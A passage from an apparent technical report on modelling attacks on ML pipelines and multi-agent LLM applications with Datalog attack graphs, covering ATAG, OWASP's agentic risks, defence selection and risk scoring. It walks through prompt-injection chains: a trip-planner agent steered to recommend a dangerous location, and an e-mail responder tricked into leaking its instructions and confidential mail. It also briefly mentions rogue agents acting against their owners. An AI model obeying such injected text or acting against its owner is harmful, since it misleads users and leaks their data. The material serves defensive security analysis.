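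None of ATAG's published rules uses the tool fact, so giving an agent a payment tool would not change the graph. No fact records which machine an agent runs on, so agents are not connected to the network around them. To connect them, an analyst must also rename `hacl` and `vulExists`, which have the same number of terms in ATAG as in MulVAL's standard vocabulary but different meanings. Otherwise, if an agent and a machine shared a label, the rules could treat a firewall entry as a conversation between agents.

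The rules also label what the attacker gains with the names of attacks. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, warns against inferring risks from attack names, since the same harm can arise through several routes. One of ATAG's privileges, for example, is "vulnerable to stressful manipulation". A privilege such as "the attacker controls this agent's output" would be more useful, because rules for other attacks could use it as a precondition.

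### A vulnerability database for language models

CVE entries supply MulVAL's facts about ordinary software, but no equivalent catalogue covered language models, so Gandhi and colleagues started one, the LLM vulnerability database. Each record describes an attack procedure on a particular model version. It lists the attack's technique in MITRE's ATLAS, the kind of tool the model had, the tool's permissions and, where available, the attack success rate. One record covers an attack on Llama 3 Instruct 8B that plants a single malicious file in the document collection the model searches for answers. The attack has a success rate of 64% and a severity of 4.0 out of 10.

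When the paper appeared, the database had 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks. At least 30 of the versions therefore had only one record each. Under the closed-world assumption, a version with one record counts as immune to every other attack, and a version with none counts as immune to all attacks. Replacing an old model with a newly released one that has no records would remove every attack path from the graph, even if the new model resists injection no better.

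ATAG uses the success rates to compute two scores. An agent's score is its number of interactions with other agents multiplied by the success rate of the attack on its model. At a 64% rate, an agent with two connections would score 1.28 and one with four would score 2.56. The number of connections is a weak measure of the damage an agent could do, because an agent with one connection and access to the company's bank account would rank below both.

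The other score is for a whole attack path. At each step, ATAG multiplies together the scores of the preconditions and a score stored with the rule, then carries the result forward. If several steps lead to the same privilege, it keeps the highest score. Ignoring the rules' own scores, three steps with success rates of 80%, 50% and 60% give a path score of 0.24. This is not a reliable probability of success, because a success rate from one experiment is a poor estimate of what will happen in another system.

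### The trip planner and the e-mail responder

Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two applications whose agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One is a trip planner with three agents that run in sequence. The first extracts the destination and dates from a traveller's request, the second researches the city on the web, and the third writes the itinerary. The attacker adds an instruction to the request, directing the research agent to a website the attacker controls. Hidden text on the site recommends a dangerous location as a good restaurant, and the last agent puts the location in the itinerary. The graph has one path with three steps, which matches the rules above.

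The e-mail responder has five agents. An orchestrator hands out the work, a fetcher collects messages, a categoriser and a prioritiser sort them, and a drafter writes and sends replies. An attacker can leak confidential data by sending the victim two e-mails. The first pressures the categoriser into including its own instructions in its output, and the drafter sends them to the attacker. From these the attacker learns how the application works, then sends a second e-mail that gets the drafter to search the mailbox for confidential messages and reply with extracts. The drafter uses only its legitimate permissions. The attack graph contains six privileges across four agents and ends in the data leak.

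The paper concludes that ATAG "successfully captured all demonstrated vulnerabilities and attack paths". The same people devised the attacks, wrote rules whose preconditions name those attacks, and entered the weaknesses as facts, so a missing path would most likely have been caused by a typing error. The result is useful because it shows that Datalog can express attacks of this kind, but it is not evidence that the rules would find an attack nobody had tried.

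Some rules follow the two demonstrations so closely that they would mislead an analyst. The data-leak rule requires the drafter to have leaked instructions first. An attacker who guessed how the application works could skip the first e-mail, but the graph would not contain that attack. Every step in the e-mail graph also depends on the orchestrator lacking an input filter. If the company added a filter that checks users' requests, the analyst would delete that fact and the graph would become empty, even though the malicious e-mail would still arrive through the fetcher.

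The trip planner has a similar gap. Its rules start with an instruction in the traveller's request, but the facts include no way for an attacker to put it there. No rule covers what is probably the more realistic attack, in which the traveller's request is innocent and the research agent comes across the attacker's page on its own.

### Assuming that the model obeys the attacker

Better rules would fix these errors, but a list of named attack procedures can never be complete. An analyst can write down the known effect of a software bug that lets an attacker run code, and only has to do so once. But an injected prompt may work in one run and fail in the next, attackers can phrase it in endless ways, and the agent may then combine its tools in an order nobody planned.

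An analyst can look up which sources an agent reads and what its accounts may do. According to *GreyZone* (2026), a study of threats to agent applications, whether a prompt injection succeeds depends on how the agent interprets the text and on the controls around the agent. Of these, an attack graph can reliably represent only the controls. The analyst can therefore treat any agent that reads the attacker's text as compromised and work out what the attacker can then reach. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a study of agent frameworks, explicitly treats the model as an untrusted planner and assumes that injection is feasible. It then examines whether the framework would carry out a tool call that the attacker chose, such as sending a refund to the wrong account. MulVAL's hypothetical bugs similarly let an analyst assume a flaw and work out its consequences.

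Some evidence supports giving structure this priority. *MCPHunt* (2026) measured how often agents connected to several MCP servers moved data where a policy forbade it, and found rates from 11.5% to 41.3% across five models. Taken alone, the way the tools combined accounted for about twice as much of the variation as the choice of model (pseudo-R² shares of 62.2% and 32.0%). These figures are descriptive, and the model still matters. Adding instructions to the prompt cut the rate to as little as 0.3%, but the effect varied across models.

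A minimal rule set for this approach needs no facts about any model's weaknesses. The rules here are an illustration and don't come from a published tool:

```
controlsAgent(Attacker, Agent) :-
    malicious(Attacker),
    canWrite(Attacker, Source),
    readsText(Agent, Source).

controlsAgent(Attacker, Next) :-
    controlsAgent(Attacker, Agent),
    passesText(Agent, Next).

dataLeak(Attacker, Data) :-
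    controlsAgent(Attacker, Agent),
    hasTool(Agent, Data, read),
    sendsOutside(Agent).
```

Anybody can write to the e-mail responder's inbox. The fetcher reads the inbox, and text passes from it through the orchestrator to the drafter. Because the drafter can read the mailbox and send messages, MulVAL derives the leak without any record of the two e-mails. In the trip planner, the attacker controls the research agent by owning a web page the agent might read, regardless of the traveller's request.

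These rules also connect to the earlier ones. Suppose the example company adds an assistant that reads customers' e-mails and corrects their records in the feature store. One more rule completes the link:

```
trainingDataAccess(Attacker, Pipeline, Model, Data,
                   write, limited) :-
    controlsAgent(Attacker, Agent),
    hasTool(Agent, Data, write),
    trainingData(Pipeline, Model, Data, _).
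```

The poisoning path now remains even if the company patches both Apache and the SQL injection bug. The attacker sends an e-mail, the assistant alters the training set, and the model trains on the altered data within the hour. The inner firewall doesn't block this path, because the assistant is supposed to connect to the feature store.

Because the analysis assumes the worst, the graph contains attacks that would often fail. A model that resists nearly all injections looks the same as one that resists none, and in the e-mail responder all five agents count as compromised. The analyst can make the graph somewhat more precise by accounting for limits on what agents can pass to each other. If a program forces the categoriser's output to be one of four fixed words, the attacker can still choose the wrong word but cannot pass an instruction on, so the analyst can leave out that `passesText`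 fact. ATAG's `hacl` has a field for the data type that could record this. Similarly, if a program outside the model checks each payment against a list of approved accounts, the analyst can treat the payment tool as out of the attacker's reach, provided that an injected instruction can't change the list.

### Graphs built from code and permissions

The leak rule finds only agents that can both read the data and send it out. A leak may instead pass through several tools, and catching it requires facts about what each tool does with its data. Most of the effort goes into writing such facts and rules. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which blocks unsafe tool calls with declarative rules similar to Datalog's, found that running the rules took negligible time compared with the language model. The larger burden was designing the vocabulary, encoding the policies and allowing exceptions for legitimate work.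 It was easy to check single calls but hard to check combinations of individually plausible ones.

Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, describe a tool that derives the facts from the agent's source code. They distrust tool descriptions, which earlier studies found to differ from the code in 10% to 13% of cases. In their running example, one tool fetches news and stores its access token, a kind of password, in the agent's shared memory. Another saves the user's preferences by sending that whole memory to a different server. Neither tool looks dangerous, but running the first and then the second sends the token to a server that doesn't need it.

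ACaM breaks the agent into components and the channels between them, such as files, shared memory and network calls, and labels each channel public, internal or secret. Ordinary program analysis then traces how the labels spread. A language model helps only where the code's structure is not enough, for example to judge whether an unfamiliar function writes to shared memory. The model can raise a channel's initial secrecy label but never lower it.

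Santra and colleagues planted known attack chains in agents and scored how well each method reconstructed them. ACaM scored 0.980 out of 1, compared with 0.903 for the best method using only a language model and at most 0.342 for program analysis alone. As with ATAG, the testers knew what they were looking for, so the results on 43 unmodified agents are more informative. In those agents, ACaM found 123 paths to running code or exposing credentials, and people confirmed that each one exists in the code. It also found about 1,800 other paths of medium to high impact, which a separate AI agent checked. An outsider may not be able to trigger every path in the code, so the strongest evidence is the ten findings for which the team built working exploits.

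ACaM analyses Python source code, so it cannot cover tools that run on another company's server. It also cannot follow code that rewrites itself or deliberately hides its behaviour. It marks anything it cannot resolve as "unknown", whereas a Datalog analysis would treat it as safe. An analyst using Datalog can avoid this by writing facts that give every tool all possible permissions until somebody has checked it.

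Permissions need the same caution, because agents usually receive far more than they use. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent that logs in to GitHub with a common type of access token gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write to every repository the user can access. In the paper's experiment with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with excessive privileges in more than 30% of cases. The facts should therefore list everything the token allows, even if the agent's task is to read one file.

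*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) shows that classifying tools is feasible on a large scale. Its automated analysis covered 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools, at about 75 seconds per tool. It identified which tools take in outside text and which read private data, the two kinds of fact that the leak rule needs most.

Once the facts exist, MulVAL's style of reasoning is enough for the basic question. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, proved that working out what a group of agents can jointly reach is equivalent to evaluating propositional Datalog, the part of the language without variables. Each rule has the form

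$$\mathsf{has}(s_1) \land \dots \land \mathsf{has}(s_k) \Rightarrow \mathsf{has}(v),$$

where the $s_i$ are capabilities that together yield capability $v$. If reading files and sending e-mail together yield exfiltration, an agent with only the first is safe and so is an agent with only the second, but the pair is not. Safety therefore can't be certified agent by agent, and a company has to rerun the analysis whenever somebody adds a tool. Spera also shows that updating an earlier result can cost less than recomputing it. Both costs grow with the number of capabilities and rules, but a full recomputation multiplies that by the total number of capabilities, and an update only by the size of the change.

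Two other systems search for dangerous combinations before an agent runs. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) examines skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task. It records what each skill can receive, produce and affect, and links two skills only if the output of one is visible to the agent or in its workspace. *AgentCap* (2026) checks a permission policy and lists the pairs of permissions an agent may hold at the same time, including those that combine sensitive data with an outside channel. It also finds legitimate workflows that the policy blocks. An analyst who only removes permissions until the attack graph is empty may break the application, because the graph doesn't show blocked workflows.

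Graphs can also help after an incident. A log may show that an agent deleted a file but not whether the instruction came from the user or from a poisoned document. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph that links a layer of fixed parts, such as models, tools and long-term memory, to a layer of events from a live run, such as goals, decisions and actions. An investigator starts from a suspicious event, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, and checks whether anybody authorised it. The researchers reconstructed four multi-step attacks this way. The method needs records of an attack that has already happened, so it can help check a predictive graph but not replace it.

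### OWASP's lists and scores

An analyst can compare a rule set for agents with the risk lists of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. ATAG's database uses categories from OWASP's list for language-model applications. In December 2025 OWASP added a list for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list and gives an incident or attack for most entries. The table shows how each entry could be represented in an attack graph that assumes models are compromised.

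| OWASP entry | Place in the graph |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | The starting assumption |
| Tool misuse | Facts about each agent's tools |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Facts about credentials, including stolen ones |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | Tool servers and packages as starting positions |
| Unexpected code execution | A rule from a code-running tool to MulVAL's `execCode` |
| Memory and context poisoning | Memory as a source that agents both write and read |
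| Insecure communication between agents | Connections that an attacker can write to |
| Cascading failures | Only in part, since honest errors can spread too |
| Exploitation of human trust | Human approval as a step that can fail |
| Rogue agents | The agent itself as the attacker |

The last entry covers agents that act against their owner's wishes without any outside attacker. The analyst can handle it by marking the agent as malicious and generating the graph again, as for an insider. The agent can reach the same parts of the system whether an injected e-mail, a faulty tool or the model itself causes the misbehaviour. Cascading failures fit this method less well, because a wrong stock figure can disrupt a supply chain without anyone gaining control of a system.

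OWASP also has a scoring proposal, AIVSS, which reached version 0.8 in 2026. It starts from a flaw's CVSS score $C$ and adds an uplift for the agent's abilities:

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(C + (10 - C)\cdot\frac{F}{10}\cdot T\right)\cdot M.$$

$F$ is the sum of ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. They include the agent's autonomy, breadth of tools, lasting memory and ability to change its own code. $T$ is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. $M$ lowers the result to account for tested safeguards, and its minimum is 0.67, a value that OWASP calls provisional. In one worked example, an employee poisons the document store that a public-relations agent relies on. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8 and the factors add up to 7.5, so the uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06 and the AIVSS score is 8.9.

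The uplift pushes most flaws towards the top of the scale. Eight of OWASP's worked examples start with CVSS scores between 5.8 and 9.4 and end between 8.9 and 10.0. Three of the eight are critical under CVSS, and seven are critical under AIVSS. OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal, so they show order but not distance, and advises users not to average them or rank flaws within the same severity band. A team that follows this advice could use the scores only to separate one of the eight flaws from the other seven.

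AIVSS scores flaws one at a time and does not account for attack paths, but an attack graph can supply one of its inputs. AIVSS requires CVSS version 4.0, which has separate ratings for damage beyond the compromised system. OWASP asks assessors to base these ratings on everything the agent can reach through its tools and through other agents, which the assume-compromise rules compute. When a minor flaw gets a high score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy, because patching the flaw would not reduce the risk much. In the example company, that could mean letting the assistant propose corrections to customer records while another program or a person applies them.

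## Generating the graph and choosing defences

With the facts and rules written, the analyst states the attacker's goal and runs MulVAL. In the example system, the goal is a wrong output from the model:

```
attackGoal(evasionAttack(attacker, pipeline1, model1, tampering)).
```

MulVAL logs each rule it applies and builds the graph from the log. With the 21 facts and the rules above, the graph has 37 nodes (18 facts, 10 attack steps and 9 privileges) and two attack paths.

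### Two paths to a wrong output

The evasion path is short and involves no software bug:

1. The outer firewall admits internet traffic to the prediction service, so the attacker can reach it.
2. The service answers anyone who reaches it, so the attacker can query the model.
3. The attacker sends altered versions of an input until the model gives a wrong answer.

The poisoning path starts at the company website:

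1. The attacker reaches the web server and uses the Apache bug to run code on it.
2. The inner firewall lets the web server connect to the feature store, so the attacker can connect too.
3. SQL injection lets the attacker change training records and their labels.
4. The next hourly training run learns from the changed records, and the new model goes live.
5. The attacker sends the chosen input and gets the wrong answer.

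The last two items are a single attack step in the graph because the rules treat retraining as a fact that must hold rather than an event.

Three facts appear in neither path. One is the firewall entry that lets the prediction service connect to the feature store, which would matter only if the attacker could run code on the prediction service. Six facts appear in both paths, including the firewall entry that makes the prediction service public. The evasion path has one fact of its own, the model's weakness to crafted inputs, and the poisoning path has eleven. If $S$ means that all six shared facts hold, $e$ is the evasion weakness and $p_1$ to $p_{11}$ are the facts that only poisoning needs, the attacker reaches the goal $G$ when

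$$G = S \land \bigl(e \lor (p_1 \land \dots \land p_{11})\bigr).$$

A defender can therefore stop the poisoning attack at any of eleven places without changing the prediction service. To stop evasion, the defender has to make $e$ or one of the shared facts false.

### Removing one fact at a time

To test a defence, the analyst deletes or changes the fact that the defence would make false and runs MulVAL again.

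| Defence | Change to the input | Evasion path | Poisoning path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the web server | Delete the Apache bug | Open | Cut |
| Fix the SQL injection | Delete the feature store's bug | Open | Cut |
| Close the route between them | Delete the inner firewall's entry for the web server | Open | Cut |
| Check data before training | None possible without a new rule | Open | Depends on the check |
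| Limit each customer's queries | Change query access from "full" to "limited" | Cut, but only on paper | Open |
| Take the service off the internet | Delete the outer firewall's entry for it | Cut | Cut |

Any one of the first three defences blocks the poisoning path, and all three are ordinary security work. Fixing the SQL injection is the most robust, because it also protects the training data from an attacker who finds another machine that can connect to the feature store. Closing the firewall route may not be possible if the website needs the data.

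Checking the data has no effect on the graph until the analyst adds the missing precondition about validation. The analyst must then decide whether the company's check would catch this attack, since a check on statistics may miss a few carefully chosen records. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, suggest digitally signing each record together with its label. In the example, a record changed through SQL injection would no longer match its signature, and the training server could reject it. This works only if the attacker cannot reach the signing key. It does not protect against records that the attacker altered before signing, or against a malicious employee who labels data.

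The entry for limiting queries is misleading. The limit blocks the evasion path because the rule for HopSkipJump requires full query access. But Bitton and colleagues leave out the transfer attack to keep the graph small. That attack uses a surrogate model and needs only a handful of queries, and the attacker in the example already has the surrogate data for it. If the analyst adds a rule for this attack, the evasion path reopens despite the limit.

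The transfer attack requires only six of the poisoning rule's ten preconditions, so anyone able to poison this model could have tried the transfer attack without breaking into anything. But poisoning can also make the model misjudge an input that the attacker leaves unaltered, which matters to somebody whose malicious program would stop working if they changed it.

Taking the service off the internet is the only measure that blocks both attack paths, but it would defeat the service's purpose. As long as the service is public and the model has the usual weakness to crafted inputs, patching the other machines or adding firewall rules between them cannot remove every attack path from the graph.

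### Choosing defences in a larger graph

Deleting facts by hand works for 18 facts but not for hundreds, because the analyst would also have to try pairs, triples and larger combinations. The general problem is to find the smallest set of facts that includes at least one from every attack path, which is known as the minimum hitting set problem. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) proves that finding the smallest set of security measures that makes a system safe is equivalent to this problem. Sheyner and Wing note that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

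Approximate methods are fast. A greedy method repeatedly picks the fact that lies on the most remaining attack paths and removes those paths, until none are left. For $n$ paths, it picks at most about $1 + \ln n$ times as many facts as the smallest set that covers every path. That limit is 5.6 times for 100 paths, but greedy choices usually come much closer to the smallest set.

Before running such a method, the analyst has to exclude the facts that nobody can change. In the example, the company can't stop the attacker from being on the internet, knowing what the model does or owning surrogate data. If it also keeps the model public, the evasion path contains no removable fact, so no hitting set exists. The method then reports failure, which is useful because it prompts the analyst to look for defences not yet represented in the facts.

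A list of attack paths can be exponentially long, so it helps to work from the facts directly. In *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs*, Noel, Jajodia and colleagues compute which initial conditions to change to keep given resources safe. The formula for $G$ above is a small example of the same idea.

Steps that many attack paths share are natural places to put defences. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) gives an example with an attacker outside a firewall and two machines behind it. Of 30 possible attack steps, eight contribute to reaching full control of the target machine, and they form three chains. All three end with the same local bug on the target, so fixing that bug blocks them all. If no patch exists, the administrator can fix the remote-login bug on the other machine, which belongs to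 the only chain that avoids the intrusion alarm. An attacker could still get in but would set off the alarm.

A drawing of an attack graph does not always show that several routes depend on the same weakness. In *Improving Attack Graph Visualization through Data Reduction and Attack Grouping*, Homer, Varikuti and colleagues analysed a network modelled on a real one, in which the attacker wants to control a power company's communication server. Several arrows lead to a key server inside the network, but most of them depend on an ordinary employee's account. Grouping the arrows by cause shows that securing this account would remove most of the routes to that server. Homer and colleagues also hide steps that take the attacker no closer to the goal, such as going back from the internal network to the public web server. This makes the problem easier to understand, but they warn that the hidden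 steps still matter when choosing defences, which should therefore be done with the full graph.

In an ML pipeline, several attack paths often meet at write access to the training data. An attacker might get that access through SQL injection, a stolen password or an AI assistant that edits customer records. Verifying the data's signatures at the training server protects against the first two, provided the stolen password does not also give access to the signing key. It would not stop an attack through the assistant if the pipeline automatically signs the assistant's corrections.

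### Weighing defences by cost

The smallest set of defences isn't always the cheapest, and a company may not be able to afford one that blocks every path. Stan, Bitton and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs*, search for the plan that leaves the least risk within a budget. They generate the attack graph once and turn it into an equation in which each defence is a switch $c_i$, equal to 0 if the defence is in place and 1 if it is not. In their small example, a database server has two bugs, with rough exploitation likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.65:

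$$R = 0.37\,c_1c_2c_4c_5 + 0.65\,c_1c_2c_3.$$

Here $c_1$ is a $20 firewall rule, $c_2$ a new $500 firewall, $c_3$ and $c_5$ are $10 fixes for one bug each, and $c_4$ is $50 antivirus software. With $10 to spend, the best choice is $c_3$, which leaves a risk of 0.37. With $20, either the firewall rule or both fixes bring it to zero. (The printed equation simply adds the two routes, so the risk without any defence comes to 1.02. Their general rule subtracts the overlap and gives 0.78.)

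Testing a plan now means setting a few switches, which is much faster than running MulVAL again. The search uses A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. It starts with every available defence and drops one at a time until the plan fits the budget, always continuing from the plan that seems likely to leave the least risk.

Stan and colleagues tried this on a modelled company network with planted flaws, once with an attacker on the internet and once with one inside. For $10, both plans patch the same public web server. For $20, the plan against the outsider also patches a second public server, because public servers are the way into the internal network, while the plan against the insider also patches an internal database. In either case, three patches and one $300 product, $330 in all, are enough to remove every modelled risk. The plan that Stan and colleagues themselves considered the best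 way to secure the network costs $2,030, mostly because it uses $1,000 network devices.

Ranking the bugs by CVSS score would have nearly reversed the order. The search patches the public web server first, although its flaw has the lowest score of the four catalogued, 7.5. The flaw with the highest score, 10, is expensive to fix and lets an attacker intercept traffic inside the network, but an outsider can exploit it only after getting in.

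The search's results depend on the prices of the defences, which Stan and colleagues assigned themselves. They do not count any harm that a defence causes, and they exclude by hand any defence that would block a service the company needs. This omission is more serious in an ML pipeline. Turning off hourly retraining costs nothing and removes a fact that the poisoning path requires, so a search that counts only purchase prices would choose it. The model would then suffer from concept drift. An analyst should estimate the cost of that loss before running the search.

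### Running time and graph size

Ammann and colleagues compare their method with a tool that records entire network states. On five machines with eight kinds of exploit, that tool ran for two hours and produced 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Their method represents the same problem with at most 229 nodes, one for each yes-or-no property of the network.

Ou and colleagues found that MulVAL's running time grew between the square and the cube of the number of machines when every machine could connect to every other. Doubling the number of machines would therefore make the analysis take four to eight times as long. Real networks are usually less connected, and their layout matters a great deal. In a star-shaped network, where all traffic passes through one central machine, the attack graph stayed the same size however many machines they added, because the only attack path goes through the centre.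 The number of bugs per machine, which they varied from 1 to 100, made less difference as the network grew.

The rules for attacks on models should add little to the time it takes to generate the graph. The rule for moving between machines applies to pairs of machines, so a fully connected network of 1,000 machines gives up to 999,000 combinations for each port. An evasion or poisoning rule applies to one model at a time, so 200 models give about 200 combinations per attacker. However, copying thousands of data jobs onto every machine in a cluster could make the graph slow to generate.

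### Privileges that an attacker can lose

This efficiency depends on monotonicity, the assumption that an attacker never loses a privilege. Under this assumption, an algorithm can work in rounds, each time adding the privileges the attacker can now gain, and stop after at most as many rounds as there are privileges.

The assumption is false for some ordinary attacks, but often this doesn't matter. For example, an exploit may crash the login service it uses, but an attacker who has gained full control can restart the service. Ammann and colleagues report that their laboratory spent over a year encoding exploits from courses for penetration testers, who break into systems with permission, and found none for which the assumption was implausible. They do not model an attacker who is caught.

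Machine-learning pipelines fit the assumption less well, because they change the model under attack every hour. Suppose the example's training server learns only from the past day's records. Poisoned records drop out after 24 hours and the model recovers, but the graph treats the attacker's control of the output as permanent. This error hardly matters if the bugs remain. The graph is still right about what the attacker can do, because the attacker can poison the data again.

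The more dangerous mistake is to overlook poisoning that has already happened. Suppose the attacker poisons the data, the company then patches both bugs, and the training set keeps old records indefinitely. A new graph has no poisoning path because the facts it depends on are gone, but the poisoned records remain and every new model learns from them. After any suspected break-in, the analyst should therefore add attacker write access to the training data as an assumed fact, and remove it only when somebody has cleaned the data or restored a copy from before the attack.

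Retraining can also disrupt an evasion attack in progress. The example system retrains hourly, so it replaces its model 120 times during the five days an attacker spends sending 5,000 queries. If 99% of crafted inputs survive each replacement, and losses are independent, only about 30% survive all 120. If 99.9% survive each replacement, about 89% survive all 120. Raff and colleagues recommend retraining as a defence for this reason and argue that even a quarterly schedule can greatly reduce an attack's success. Successive models may be very similar, though, so a team should measure the survival rate by saving some crafted inputs and trying them on later versions.

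Monitoring can also remove an attacker's privilege. If performance falls, operators may roll back to the previous model, which ends an attack that ruins overall accuracy. A backdoor that affects only a few inputs would probably not trigger a rollback. Rolling back can also restore a privilege, because an adversarial input that had stopped working may work again on the older model.

An analyst who needs to model the loss of privileges can use a state graph for a small part of the system. Four yes-or-no questions give only 16 states: whether the data is poisoned, whether the live model is poisoned, whether an alarm has sounded and whether operators have rolled back. MulVAL can still model the surrounding machines.

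### Whether the model needs robust training

The defence table does not test the option of making the model itself harder to fool. Robust training usually does this by including crafted inputs in the training data. According to Raff and colleagues, it can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. They argue that most companies don't need it immediately, because either attacks are unlikely or a measure outside the model works better.

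Part of their case is a break-even calculation. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy that robust training sacrifices, and $p$ the share of predictions that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model is wrong equally often on attacks and on ordinary inputs. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

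$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}.$$

If both errors cost the same, this reduces to $z = pA$. When a model is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of predictions, a robust version can give up 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. This threshold is very sensitive to the costs. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust version can give up 8.7 points and still be worth having. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad and cannot be made to repay it.

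Choosing defences also requires judging which attacks are realistic for an average company. Raff and colleagues consider attacks that require full knowledge of the model impractical, since an attacker who has stolen that much usually has easier ways to do harm. They consider poisoning unrealistic unless the company is negligent, and call only evasion with limited knowledge realistic. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. These ratings are their own estimates. They searched for real cases of poisoning without full knowledge and found none, but victims may not have noticed.

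An attack graph can check some of this for a particular system. In the example, it contradicts the rating for poisoning, because two known bugs lead from the internet to the training data. It still supports the remedy, because a patch cuts that path without robust training. The graph can also show whether full knowledge of the model is hard to get. If the company deploys a public model unchanged, the attacker has that knowledge from the start, which removes one reason for doing without robust training.

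For evasion, the defences that appear in the graph depend on where the analyst places the goal. If the goal is "a wrong output", the only ways to cut the path are to restrict queries or change the model. Defences downstream of the model appear only if the goal lies beyond it. For example, if the model screens payments and the goal is "a fraudulent payment leaves the company", the path continues past the model, and getting past a second check, by a person or by a rule that does not use machine learning, becomes a precondition for the attack.

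An attack graph cannot provide values for $p$, $c_a$ or $z$. It can show that someone could attack a model, but not whether many people would try. Raff and colleagues suggest estimating the attack rate by carefully rechecking a random sample of predictions. If 1,000 rechecked predictions include no successful attack, the rate is probably below 0.3%, and at equal costs a 95% accurate model should give up less than 0.3 percentage points of accuracy for robustness.

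That estimate describes past attackers, who may have had easier targets. Raff and colleagues expect crafted inputs to become the easiest way in as companies improve their ordinary security, and they advise planning for robust models in the long term. In the example system, patching Apache alone leaves evasion as the only path in the graph.

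## Turning attack paths into risk scores

The example's attack graph contains two paths to a wrong output but does not rank them. Bitton and colleagues rank paths by giving each one a risk score. The calculation takes only a few lines, and most of the problems come from its inputs and from the assumption that the steps of an attack succeed or fail independently.

### The formula

The risk of a node $a$ is the harm that follows if an attacker reaches it, multiplied by the likelihood of reaching it:

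$$\text{Risk}(a) = I_a \cdot LH(a).$$

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. Likelihoods start at the facts. A fact that describes a weakness gets 0.35, 0.61 or 0.71, with higher values for weaknesses that are easier to exploit. Every other fact, such as a firewall entry or the attacker's surrogate data, gets 1. An attack step $r$ needs all of its preconditions, so its likelihood is their product. A privilege $d$ needs only one working attack step, so its likelihood is the chance that at least one succeeds:

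$$LH(r) = \prod_{c \to r} LH(c), \qquad LH(d) = 1 - \prod_{r \to d}\bigl(1 - LH(r)\bigr).$$

Bitton and colleagues write the formula for privileges using inclusion-exclusion, which gives the same result. They add the likelihoods of the attack steps, subtract the product of each pair, add the product of each triple, and so on. For two steps with likelihoods $x$ and $y$, this gives $x + y - xy$. They subtract $xy$ because $x + y$ double-counts the cases in which both steps work.

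The three likelihoods come from version 2 of CVSS, which grades a bug's "access complexity" as high (0.35), medium (0.61) or low (0.71). CVSS also has fields for where on the network the attacker must be and whether they must log in. Bitton and colleagues leave those out because the graph already has nodes for them, so including them would count the same obstacles twice.

CVSS does not cover models that crafted inputs can fool. For such weaknesses, Bitton and colleagues take the likelihood from a scoring system they designed.

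### CMLVSS and its eight experts

CMLVSS scores adversarial machine-learning attacks from 0 to 10, as CVSS does for software bugs. A score has four parts: the access and knowledge an attacker needs, the impact, the complexity the victim's pipeline adds (for example, through data validation or A/B testing), and the attack's performance (how often it works).

Nobody had data on how much each attribute should count, so Bitton and colleagues asked eight experts in security and adversarial machine learning. People are bad at ranking more than 20 attributes, and comparing every attribute with every other takes too long. The team therefore used the analytic hierarchy process, an established method for group decisions, which arranges the attributes in a tree so that experts compare only pairs on the same level. For example, the experts judged whether surrogate data or control over a sensor's readings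 is harder for an attacker to obtain, and rated the difference on a nine-point scale.

The method also catches contradictions. An expert who ranks A above B and B above C should not rank C above A, and anyone whose answers were too inconsistent had to revise them. Agreement between the experts was 0.75 on Kendall's W, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Bitton and colleagues count anything above 0.6 as strong. An attack's severity is then a weighted average of its attributes:

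| Attack | Severity |
|---|---|
| Copying the model through queries | 8.0 |
| Evasion that sees only the final label | 7.9 |
| Membership inference through queries | 7.7 |
| Evasion that sees confidence scores | 7.6 |
| Stealing the model's file | 7.0 |
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | 6.9 |
| Poisoning with a stand-in model | 6.3 to 6.8 |
| Poisoning with full knowledge of the model | 5.6 |

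The experts gave the most weight to what an attacker needs, so attacks that work from outside with queries alone score highest. Poisoning scores low despite its impact because the attacker has to write to the training data. The two scores for evasion with a stand-in model are probably swapped. The attack scores 7.6 if the attacker has the real training data but only 7.1 if they have similar data, which is easier to get, yet the accompanying text lists the version with similar data among the most severe attacks.

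Experts can agree and still be wrong, and eight people who have read the same papers may share the same mistakes. *FRAME* (2025), a newer method from Ben-Gurion University, where most of the CMLVSS team worked, is for system owners who know their own system but not adversarial machine learning. Across six applications, including an email security system, its results closely matched those of experts, so its evaluation also relies on expert judgment.

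The path calculation uses only the performance and impact parts of CMLVSS, with performance supplying the likelihood. It does not use the severity scores in the table. The graph itself covers the attacker's access and knowledge.

### Scoring the two paths

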